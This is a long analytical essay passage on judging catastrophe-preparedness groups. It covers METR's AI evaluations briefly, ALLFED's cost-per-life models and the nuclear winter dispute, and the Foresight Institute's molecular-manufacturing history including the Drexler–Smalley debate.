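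METR's staff have publicly corrected the impression that METR formally oversees all the leading companies and would raise the alarm about anything serious. Cotra thinks verifying companies' safety claims is a valuable role for evaluators, but that talk of it is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and company claims are too vague to confirm or refute. For now she would rather evaluators produced new evidence and published as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge which evaluators are good.

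This is a good answer where METR can follow it. Readers of its Hugging Face report could see much of what the investigators saw. Readers of the November assessment could not, so they had to trust METR's judgement on what was probably the highest-stakes question.

METR could refuse to publish under such conditions, and threatening to do so might win it better ones. But refusing would leave the public with only the company's own account, and METR found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. Even with most of the evidence missing, readers of the November assessment learned something they would not have learned from the company.

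## ALLFED: estimating lives saved in a famine that has not happened

METR can often find out within months whether an AI company has taken its advice. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) offers advice that governments would need only after a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war whose smoke blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. ALLFED wants them to know by then how to feed everyone until farming recovers. The American engineer David Denkenberger co-founded it in 2017. Nobody can watch its plans work before a disaster, so he and several colleagues have estimated how many lives such preparation could be expected to save per dollar.

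### Food without harvests

Denkenberger and the engineer Joshua Pearce set out ALLFED's founding argument in a 2014 book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. The world stores less than a year's food, and a nuclear winter could cut harvests for more than a decade. Storing enough to fill that gap would be expensive, and buying it quickly would raise prices for people already hungry. But people can turn some of the energy in dead trees, leaves and natural gas into food. Mushrooms grow on wood, some bacteria that live on natural gas make good animal feed, and enzymes developed for biofuel can break plant fibre down into sugar.

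Two years later Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, applied the idea to a milder disaster, a 10% fall in world food production. Grain supplies about half of the world's calories, and livestock eat 35% of it, so feeding them something else would make up for a shortfall of about 18%. The main danger would be high food prices. Grain would cost about three times as much, and governments might restrict exports, as India, Vietnam, Egypt and China did in 2008. Poor people could starve while there was still enough food for everyone.

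ALLFED's core assumptions are that the food needed in such a famine could be produced, that hardly anyone in power knows this, and that testing the methods and telling governments beforehand costs little compared with the lives at stake. *Theory of Change for the threat of Global Catastrophic Food Failure (GCFF)* starts from protocols, pilot schemes and work with governments and companies, which should lead to national response plans and investment in the new foods. An evaluator could check all of this before a famine, but not whether a government would follow its plan during one.

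### The formula

Estimates of harm prevented nearly all follow the same formula:

cost per life saved = cost of the project ÷ (probability of the disaster × deaths it would cause × share of those deaths the project would avert × chance that the project works)

In an invented example, the risk of a global famine is 0.5% a year and a project stays useful for 20 years, so the chance of a famine in that time is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. The famine would kill 1 billion people. The project has a 20% chance of working, and if it worked it would avert 1% of those deaths. Multiplying these figures gives about 190,000 expected lives saved. If the project costs $100 million, that is about $520 per expected life saved.

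That would be an excellent result, since Denkenberger and Pearce used a figure of about $3,000 a life for the best charities working in poor countries. But a sceptic could reasonably halve the estimated deaths, the share averted and the chance of success, which together would raise the cost eightfold, to about $4,200 a life. An optimist who doubled the same three inputs would get about $65.

The $520 is also an average over very different outcomes. The project has a 98% chance of saving nobody, either because no famine comes or because the project fails when one does, and a 2% chance of saving 10 million people. Funders who accept bets like this call this approach hits-based giving.

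### Thirty-two thousand runs

Denkenberger and Pearce gave each input a range rather than a single value and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every input and calculates the result. They used a refined version of this method with 32,000 draws and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

They estimated that a 10% food shortfall has a 0.3% to 3% chance of happening each year and would kill 20 million to 2 billion people, with a median of 400 million. They then divided preparation into four stages, each building on the one before.

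| Stage completed | Cost of the stage | Chance that the new foods feed everyone | Years it stays useful | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1–1% | – | – |
| Planning | $1–30 million | 1–10% | 3–30 | $0.30–300 |
| Research | $10–100 million | 3–30% | 6–60 | $0.30–400 |
| Development | $10–100 million | 7–70% | 6–60 | $0.20–400 |
| Training | $10–100 billion | 9–90% | 10 | $200–700,000 |

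A calculation with values near the middle of the ranges shows why the planning figure is so low. If the yearly risk of 400 million deaths is 1%, a plan that raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points saves an expected 120,000 lives a year, or 1.2 million over ten years. If the plan costs $5 million, that is about $4 per life saved.

Denkenberger and Pearce rested their case on the upper limit of $400 a life, which is still far less than $3,000. That limit depends partly on an easily missed assumption. They thought it unreasonable that a plan would raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point, so they excluded smaller improvements from every run, and they did the same for the other stages. As a result, none of the 32,000 runs included a plan that saved no lives because governments ignored it. A plan that raised the chance by only a hundredth of a point would cost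 about $1,250 a life instead of $4.

They had little evidence for the chances in the table. For a world without preparation, they estimated from the audience figures for about ten articles, podcasts and talks that at least 700,000 people had come across the idea, and reasoned that some of them might spread it in a crisis. They ran the simulation 32,000 times to see what their guesses implied, but acknowledged that the final ranges were only as reliable as the ranges that went in.

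Denkenberger and Pearce (2017) used less optimistic numbers in a separate model for the United States, *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States*. They assumed a 0.3% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the country. Their upper limit for the cost was $20,000 per life saved, far below the millions of dollars that Americans typically pay to save a life.

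### Would anyone listen?

Outsiders have examined two parts of the chance of success, whether the foods could be made in time and whether governments would act.

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, considered an extreme case in which all farming stops at once and cannot restart. The paper concluded that at least some countries might be able to produce enough food by other means before their stocks ran out. It recommended designing and piloting the factories beforehand, as ALLFED does. This is good support for the technical claim, but it does not show that everyone could be fed.

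CEARCH, a research group that looks for cost-effective causes, thought the best opportunity was persuading governments. Its *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* estimates that a $1 million advocacy campaign in a few important countries would avert 6,000 deaths in expectation, or about $170 a death. The campaign would press governments to distribute food effectively, keep trade open and adapt their farming. Some feedback on the estimate was that CEARCH had undervalued research, since much of its analysis relied on studies produced by groups like ALLFED. That is a fair defence of ALLFED's research, but it also means that CEARCH's figure is not fully independent confirmation of ALLFED's.

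In a crisis, ALLFED would depend on others to hear its advice and carry it out. Denkenberger suggested in *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* that the message might reach leaders through the press, social media or contacts in the American, British and Indian governments. ALLFED's work might also have prompted governments to make secret plans, but an evaluator who gives it credit for that possibility can never treat a lack of public plans as evidence against its influence. Historians of Pugwash have the same difficulty with Soviet advice of which no record has been found, though some records may still turn up in an archive.

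ALLFED has at least changed its calculations in response to criticism. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* compares the foods with work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The version that drew partly on a survey of researchers gave about 99% confidence that the foods were the better investment for the next dollar, and about 86% for the hundred-millionth.

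Three evaluators for The Unjournal, which publishes experts' evaluations of research, rated the paper 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest objected that a comparison with AI safety could make the foods look good merely because the case for AI safety was poor. This evaluator also noted that the "expert" version of the model came from one of the paper's co-authors, and that the calculation did not discount benefits in the distant future. The same review called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could remove about 40% of the harm of a full-scale nuclear war.

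The authors replied that the co-author had not seen the survey version before choosing his own numbers. They agreed that the $86 million cost estimate was probably too low and had since raised it. Evaluators can correct a cost estimate because people know roughly what research and factories cost, but nobody has comparable experience for estimating the chance that a government will follow a plan after a nuclear war.

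### How much smoke would rise

ALLFED's best-known scenario is nuclear winter, and scientists disagree about whether it would happen. According to the theory, which dates from the 1980s, nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and some of the fires would merge into firestorms. The rising heat would carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years.

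Researchers centred on Rutgers University estimate that 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions over cities would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and cool the world by 1 to 2°C, and that a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 larger weapons would put up 150 million tonnes and cool it by more than 12°C. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after such a war. They assumed that nobody would adapt the food system effectively, which is the failure ALLFED exists to prevent.

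Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reached a very different result in 2018. They simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons and found significant global cooling highly unlikely, because too little soot would rise high enough. The disagreement is partly about how much fuel a modern city contains and how readily that fuel would feed a firestorm.

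Reisner's team also simulated dry air, but water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which pushes the smoke higher. *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* concludes that researchers should not use dry simulations to estimate how high the smoke rises. This weakens the most reassuring model, but it does not show that the most alarming one is correct. The war that Reisner's team simulated was also far smaller than one between Russia and NATO would be.

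Bean, who blogs about naval history, argued in *Nuclear Winter* (2022) that a 2008 paper by Brian Toon and colleagues had overstated the soot at six points, by factors of 1.5 to about 8.5. The six factors multiply to about 191, which would reduce the soot from 180 million tonnes to less than 1 million and the nuclear winter to 0.2°C of cooling. ALLFED's cost per life saved also comes from a chain of estimates, so errors in it could compound in the same way even if no single one looks outrageous.

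Disagreements of this size are not unusual in the field. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of extreme disasters. Two groups had used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also found that people in the field kept citing poor estimates when better ones existed.

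In 2021 Congress ordered a review of the evidence on nuclear war, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It defines four possible wars, of 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, for future researchers to model. The committee did no modelling and did not estimate how much any of these wars would cool the world. It found that uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the effects on society, and is especially large for the fires and their smoke and for how people would respond. Older studies had assumed arsenals much larger than today's, and some had assumed that countries would use every weapon, when half was more likely.

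The committee called for several teams to run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists do. That would show whether Rutgers and Los Alamos disagree because their models differ or because they start with different fires.

### What ALLFED did about the dispute

Michael Hinge, an economist who has worked for ALLFED, argued in reply to *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* that its mild result depended on firestorms being unlikely, an assumption the evidence did not support. He also thought there were too few studies for anyone to be highly confident either way.

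ALLFED has also begun to collect its own evidence. Crop models are not designed for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, ALLFED joined researchers at Pennsylvania State University to grow plants under those conditions in controlled chambers. These trials can show how much food would grow in a nuclear winter, but not how much soot a nuclear war would send into the atmosphere.

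ALLFED also works on disasters that don't involve smoke, including the loss of electricity and industry, and pandemics that keep essential workers at home. It released 16 research papers in 2025, on subjects ranging from disrupted trade to nutrition in a nuclear winter. ALLFED (2025) now also emphasises that AI could help someone engineer a crop disease.

ALLFED's case never rested on nuclear winter alone, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it adds new dangers whenever an old one comes into doubt. In the 2016 model, accidental nuclear war contributed about 0.2% to the yearly risk, and extreme weather that ruins several major harvests at once contributed about 1%.

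But the smoke still matters to ALLFED, because foods that need no sunlight are most useful when smoke blocks the sun. After a year of bad weather, governments could save most people with the measures that CEARCH favours, such as keeping trade open, and by feeding less grain to animals. If nuclear winters are mild, ALLFED's gas-eating bacteria would be much less valuable, though its plans for trade and rationing would still be nearly as useful.

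A donor can take the dispute into account without settling it. Suppose the billion deaths in the invented example depend on a severe nuclear winter, and the donor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a nuclear war would cause one. The cost per life saved rises fivefold, from $520 to about $2,600. That is still comparable with the best charities in poor countries, so doubts about the smoke would not by themselves rule the project out. Doubts about whether anyone would follow the plan could raise the cost much further, and scientists have studied that question far less.

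### Sharing the credit

Even if every input were right, several organisations might claim the same lives. Suppose a research group designs a new food, a government adopts it and a company builds the factories, and together they save 9 million people. Suppose also that all 9 million would have died if any one of the three had stayed out. Each has then saved 9 million people by the counterfactual test, and the three claims add up to 27 million.

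Shapley values avoid this double-counting. Each participant's Shapley value is the average number of extra lives saved when it joins, taken over every order in which the three could join the effort one at a time. Whoever joins last adds all 9 million and the others add none. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 3 million. Shapley values also correct the opposite error. If two charities could each have supplied the plan alone, the counterfactual test credits neither, because removing either one would change nothing, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally between them.

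Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, considered how to apply this to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Sempere calls exact Shapley values "even more impossible" than randomised trials, because they would need a separate world for each combination of contributors. As a rough substitute, Sempere suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps needed for success. If the invented project needed a government and a company as equal partners, its cost per life saved would rise from $520 to about $1,570.

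A donor who is confident that the government and the company will act anyway should use the full counterfactual figure, because without the donation all 9 million people would die. But if the donor, the government and the company each quote 9 million to their own funders, those funders may together pay three times what they think the lives are worth.

### What a basis point is worth

In work he did some years ago for SoGive, which advises donors, Sempere also asked how much a funder should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01%. He guessed that funders had between $3 billion and $15 billion to spend on this, and that the total risk over roughly the next century was 7% to 30%. If spending all the money could eliminate all the risk, each basis point would cost about $5.4 million. Sempere would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper.

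To set a ceiling on cost, he imagined a project that employed 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and prevented a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. That comes to about $3 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk removed. He would reject anything more expensive, because even the whole of humanity could not afford to solve the problem that way.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reached a similar ceiling by a different method. In 2023 it compared twelve hypothetical projects, each costing $100 million, with malaria nets, counting only people who would live in the next 120 to 180 years. Projects that cost roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a basis point would do about as much good per dollar as nets, and those that cost about $600 million a basis point would do ten times as much.

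The results depended on how averse donors were to failure. Some projects had a 45% chance of raising the risk if they had any effect, and even a slight aversion to doing harm made those projects worse than doing nothing. Food research might also backfire, for instance if leaders who expected their people to survive took greater risks with nuclear weapons. The chance of backfiring seems much lower than 45%, but the 2016 model leaves it out.

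According to its authors, the long-term model of the foods implied about 500 basis points for each billion dollars, or $2 million per basis point, which would pass Sempere's strictest test. But Sempere singled out ALLFED as hard to model, because its effect depends on others listening and acting. A threshold is little use to a funder whose estimate of a project's cost-effectiveness could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

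### Whether the future makes the numbers bigger

Some estimates of this kind are enormous because they count people who have not been born. If humanity might last a million centuries, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction seems worth more than anything else a donor could do. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this conclusion is hard to reconcile with another belief its defenders often hold, that extinction is quite likely.

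Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving the present century is then worth v ÷ r, counting this century and any later ones. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a higher risk makes the project more likely to matter now but also makes humanity more likely to die out soon afterwards.

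If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher estimate of the risk lowers its value. Removing a tenth of a point is a hundred times less valuable when the risk is 20% a century than when it is 0.2%. Thorstad also considers the case where value grows steadily from one century to the next. A 10% cut in a 20% risk is then worth half as much as the present century, and the same proportional cut in a 0.02% risk is worth 500 times as much as the present century.

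Thorstad thinks the best way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that humanity is passing through a time of perils, when risk is high for a few centuries and then falls permanently to a very low level. Surviving the present period would then make a long, safe future possible. Thorstad finds little evidence that the risk will fall so far, and the dispute depends on whether it will. Someone who expects better institutions or technology to make the world permanently safe can accept the model and still think that reducing extinction risk is hugely important.

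This objection applies to ALLFED's long-term model but hardly to the 2016 one, which counts only people a famine would kill. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, and Carl Shulman, who had commented on the 2016 paper, make a similar case to governments. They argue that the cost-benefit analysis officials already use for road safety and pollution would justify far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations did not count.

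Thornley and Shulman consider a $400 billion American programme over ten years, which would include measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since 5 billion is more than half of humanity, the average American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more, and at $7 million each these lives would be worth $1.27 trillion. Thornley and Shulman then assume that the whole benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. That is well above the programme's cost, even without counting anyone outside the United States.

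They were careful to use low values for lives and a high discount rate, but they had much less evidence for the 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so a sceptic who thinks the effect is half as large would reject it. As in the 2016 model, the least certain input is the chance that preparation changes what happens.

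ALLFED depends mainly on donors, and few of them seem to take such estimates at face value. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger asked for $800,000 in 2025 and warned that ALLFED would have to halve its budget without new support, as funders were turning to AI safety. If a dollar given to ALLFED did as much as a dollar spent on planning in the 2016 model, $800,000 would save some 200,000 expected lives. Donors who believed even a tenth of that would be paying $40 a life, and would probably have met ALLFED's needs unless they thought the same money would save more lives through AI safety.

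## The Foresight Institute: founders whose technology chemists called impossible

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, and Christine Peterson started the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, in 1986 to prepare society for molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by guiding individual molecules into place. The technology did not exist, but they expected it to be developed. A Nobel Prize-winning chemist later called it impossible. Forty years after the institute's founding, nobody has built such a machine or proved that it cannot work.

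### Assemblers and grey goo

Drexler described the technology that year in a popular book, *Engines of Creation*. The technology's central device was the assembler, a molecule-sized machine that would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions so that they bonded where its designer wanted. In *Nanotechnology*, an article in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News, Baum (2003) lists some of what Drexler expected from assemblers, including manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality and the colonisation of the solar system.

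An assembler that could make almost anything could also make another assembler. If one assembler and all its descendants each made a copy every day, there would be about a billion (2^30) after 30 days. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "bacteria" could out-compete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario known as grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) recalled including it because the public might otherwise be so taken with the technology's benefits that it ignored the dangers.

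Foresight's core assumptions were that molecular manufacturing was possible and that somebody would eventually develop it. An organisation that believed only the first might have campaigned for a ban. Drexler believed both, and argued that the danger of abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to do the research. He later wrote that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. Foresight therefore promoted the technology while warning about its dangers.

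### Rules for machines that nobody had built

In its early years Foresight had few technical critics to answer. When Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990) discussed nanotechnology in the magazine Whole Earth Review, the editor, Kevin Kelly, remarked that public debate had contained no technical criticism. Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist, challenged the engineering, Drexler replied, and Steven Levy reported on the first conference about the issues the technology raised. Foresight went on to hold regular conferences and to award nanotechnology research prizes named after the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 lecture had inspired Drexler.

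Foresight's most direct attempt to prevent harm was a set of safety guidelines for developers, which Drexler, Peterson and others began drafting at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The main rule in the version Foresight published in 2000 is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines suggest making replicators depend on a fuel that does not occur in nature, so that they could not run outside the laboratory, or sending their instructions by broadcast, so that they would stop when the signal did. Developers could also encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it, which would prevent the replicator from evolving.

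The drafters preferred self-regulation to a treaty, reasoning that even a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. Their model was the safety guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health had issued for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which privately funded researchers had followed even though they did not have to. But biologists were already splicing genes when they received those guidelines, and the rules covered experiments they wanted to do the following month, whereas no one was close to building a replicator in 2000.

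The drafters hoped that organisations funding the research would adopt the guidelines, a measure of success much like METR's. In a Foresight Institute press release, the head of Zyvex, an early nanotechnology company, fully supported the guidelines and noted that two of the company's senior scientists had helped prepare them. Zyvex gave up nothing by agreeing. METR can at least wait to see whether an AI company keeps its promises when doing so becomes expensive, but no company has ever been in that position with Foresight's guidelines.

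### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon. His interest in nanotechnology began when he read *Engines of Creation* in 1991. By 2001 he was a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's molecular-scale research programme, and he thought that talk of runaway machines threatened public support for it.

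Smalley set out his scientific objections in Scientific American in September 2001, in an article that Hal Finney (2001) excerpted for an online mailing list. The electrons that bond one atom to another respond to every atom nearby, so a machine that adds an atom to a structure must also control the atoms around it. Smalley imagined a machine with one arm for each atom it had to control. The reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, roughly the width of six or seven carbon atoms, and the arms are themselves made of atoms, so they cannot all fit (the "fat fingers" problem). The atom being moved will also tend to stick to the arm that carries it (the "sticky fingers" problem). Smalley concluded that self-copying mechanical robots of this kind were "simply not possible in our world".

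In an open letter on Foresight's website in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and bonds would already hold the atoms in each molecule in place. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that enzymes work in water, and that an enzyme-based machine could not make steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant something that worked like an enzyme but without water, he said, it would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

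Drexler answered that the machines would contain no enzymes. He described a miniature factory, with conveyors that carry molecules and devices that press them together at chosen points. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet at random, so many react in the wrong place. A machine that kept them apart until they were correctly aligned would avoid most of these side reactions, and Drexler calculated that it could perform a million or more steps a second as reliably as a computer switches bits. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or make something else.

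In his final letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably this way was "very, very short", and that a machine would need something much like an enzyme, and therefore a liquid, to do better. Smalley had recently read essays by Houston schoolchildren, many of whom were worried about self-copying robots, and he told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children."

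Each side claimed that the other had conceded. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea could not work. The Foresight Institute announced that Smalley now accepted that assemblers could do precise chemistry with tools like enzymes, but it left out his view that such machines could not make most useful materials.

Drexler was right that he had not designed the machine Smalley criticised in the fingers argument. But *Engines of Creation* had encouraged the misreading by describing machines that would add a few atoms at a time to a surface "in virtually any stable pattern". Drexler also never answered Smalley's best question, which was what specific reactions would work. He replied with general principles and a reference to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book.

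Drexler and Smalley mainly disagreed about how many reactions a machine can carry out by position alone, and how reliably. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a part that takes 1,000 steps comes out right only 37% of the time, and a part that takes 10,000 steps almost never does. If only one step in a million fails, even the larger part comes out right 99% of the time. Smalley's claim that only a very short list of reactions would work is also weaker than his claim of impossibility, since a short list might be enough if it included the reactions needed to build with carbon.

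Chemists can investigate these questions by calculation and experiment. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, later discussed the details in correspondence on Soft Machines, a nanotechnology blog, and praised Robert Freitas and his colleagues for proposing a detailed strategy. One reader who had spent days studying the subject called Moriarty's letters the first solid technical criticism of Drexler's ideas and complained that Smalley had argued in metaphors.

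### What the official reviews found

Peterson had asked Congress in April 2003 for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, and Drexler repeated the request in both of his letters to Smalley. Foresight deserves some credit for asking outsiders to test its core assumption. Congress passed a nanotechnology law that year, but the feasibility study it required was of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up without a machine to guide them. A newsletter that Foresight quoted in *TNT Weekly* compared this to studying whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) warned that omitting molecular manufacturing might leave the country unprepared.

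According to the American journal The New Atlantis (2004), politicians who talked about nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's vision, although the industry's lobbyists dismissed it as fantasy. If so, Foresight helped win support for a programme that then left out Foresight's central idea.

In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Academy of Sciences committee compared Drexler's calculations with a 1903 paper on space travel by the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Drexler had used accepted science to analyse devices that nobody could yet build, which put the work outside both ordinary science and ordinary engineering. The committee found that the speed, error rates and efficiency of the manufacturing he proposed "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It noted that a model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it.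 It recommended funding experiments to link the theory to something researchers could demonstrate.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, was more dismissive in 2004. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), it had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to develop them. Drexler had published a paper on molecular manufacturing in the Royal Society's own journal in 1995, but that paper was theoretical, and the Royal Society may have meant experiments. Still, the Royal Society gave the subject only two pages, which relied on the Smalley debate, one paper by Drexler and a colleague, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. Open Philanthropy also thought those pages dealt mainly with the assemblers of 1986 rather than Drexler's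 later factories.

Neither review found a specific error in Drexler's calculations. This is only weak evidence that they are correct, because the Royal Society hardly looked for errors and the Academy's committee had few experiments to check the calculations against.

### From accident to misuse

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of molecular manufacturing, published a paper arguing that the technology did not need self-copying robots. A desktop factory full of tiny machines, each fixed in place and doing one job, would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a practical reason to take on the difficult engineering of a free-living replicator. Such a factory could make another factory if somebody gave it materials and instructions, so production could grow just as fast, but it could not gather its own materials or escape.

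Drexler now called grey goo an "obsolete distraction", though he maintained that the laws of physics did not rule it out. He thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology in a world of economic and military competition. He also regretted the catchy name and wished he had described factories sooner, so that people would have pictured a machine with rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer.

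*Nanosystems* described the factories in 1992, before Smalley's criticism, which is evidence against the suspicion that Drexler changed the theory to escape it. The dates do raise a question about Foresight's priorities. Drexler wrote in 2004 that researchers had begun to discard small self-copying systems more than a decade earlier, yet Foresight's guidelines of 2000 still dealt largely with how to contain them. The change also did not settle the dispute over feasibility, since the factories would rely on the same disputed chemistry as the assemblers.

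The draft *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) updated the guidelines. It distinguished the toxic effects of materials already on sale, which ordinary health regulation could handle, from the risks of molecular factories, which Neil Jacobstein thought might take more than a decade to develop. He thought the main risk from the factories was what people might make with them, such as very large quantities of cheap, powerful weapons. Terrorists might also build a free-living replicator on purpose, though with considerable difficulty.

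Once misuse became the main concern, a voluntary code was much less useful. Developers may follow a rule against accidents because an accident would harm them too, but a government that wants better weapons has no such reason to hold back. Jacobstein accepted that regulation, monitoring and some kind of defence would also be necessary, but Foresight was poorly placed to provide any of them.

### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

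Phoenix had already founded a second organisation on the same premise, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, with Mike Treder in December 2002. In its first press release, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) described a world in which people used the technology widely for good purposes and "effective administration" limited its misuse. In August 2005 the Center formed a task force of more than sixty people to recommend policies. ScienceBlog reported Treder's claim that progress towards desktop molecular manufacturing was faster than when the Center began.

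By 2014 Phoenix had changed his mind about the safest route to the technology. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, he preferred an open community of hobbyists and academics to a secret government project. He feared that a country with a clear lead could multiply its weapons so quickly that its rivals might attack first to prevent it. He expected an open community to progress gradually, with no country getting far ahead. Anyone who had acted on his earlier view would have favoured the route he later thought more dangerous. Neither view had been tested, because neither kind of project was known to exist.

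Phoenix also blamed the field's isolation partly on its own warnings. In the mid-1990s, an interest in molecular manufacturing began to limit scientists' careers. Some people doubted the technology was possible, and leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry opposed it because they feared that talk of its dangers would cost them government money. Phoenix estimated that the world was spending about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing.

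If molecular manufacturing is possible and dangerous, Foresight's warnings may have reduced the risk of harm by making the technology disreputable and so delaying it. But Drexler wanted responsible countries to develop it first, so the delay was a failure by the standards of his own strategy.

### Foresight moves on

Foresight had begun to spread its efforts by the mid-2000s. From July 2005 it took part in international work on nanotechnology standards, covering topics such as terminology and the safety of materials. It also adopted six challenges for nanotechnology: energy, clean water, health, farming, computing and space. In 2013 its revenue was $814,135, while the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a sister organisation with a narrower purpose, had $2,194.

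By 2026 the change had gone further. The Foresight Institute describes itself as a research organisation that advances science and technology "for the benefit of life" through grants, events, prizes and fellowships. Its staff includes the manager of an "AI Node" in Berlin and the director of a programme called Existential Hope. In its mission statement, listed on Charity Navigator's *The Foresight Institute*, it promises to support science that is "too ambitious or interdisciplinary for legacy institutions" and does not mention molecular manufacturing or its dangers.

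Foresight's interest in AI has some continuity with its origins, since *Engines of Creation* named both "thinking machines" and replicating assemblers as basic threats to life on Earth. Its general mission of supporting ambitious science is a larger change. Foresight can report its grants and fellows each year whether or not anyone ever builds a molecular factory, which makes it easier to fund and evaluate. But its success in supporting science provides little evidence about whether its founders were right in 1986.

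### Prudence or error

Open Philanthropy's 2015 inquiry found no generally accepted proof or refutation of molecular manufacturing. Most of the five specialists it interviewed, including some of Drexler's critics, thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle. The inquiry was brief and drew heavily on Drexler, with whom its author had once worked. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024), which uses a newer name for the technology, found that it was still at an early stage and that much of the literature on it was old and speculative.

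Molecular manufacturing has not arrived in forty years. The sooner someone expected it, the more this should lower their confidence that it is possible. Suppose that in 1986 two people each thought there was an even chance that it was possible. The first thought that if it was possible, it had a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, and the second put that chance at 0.5%. By 2026 the first should have lowered their probability that it is possible from 50% to about 1.5%, and the second only to 45%.

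Advocates can also blame the delay on a lack of money. Drexler and Phoenix suggested to Open Philanthropy that a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met, so the forecast was never tested. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard. The delay is hardly evidence against Drexler unless Jones is right.

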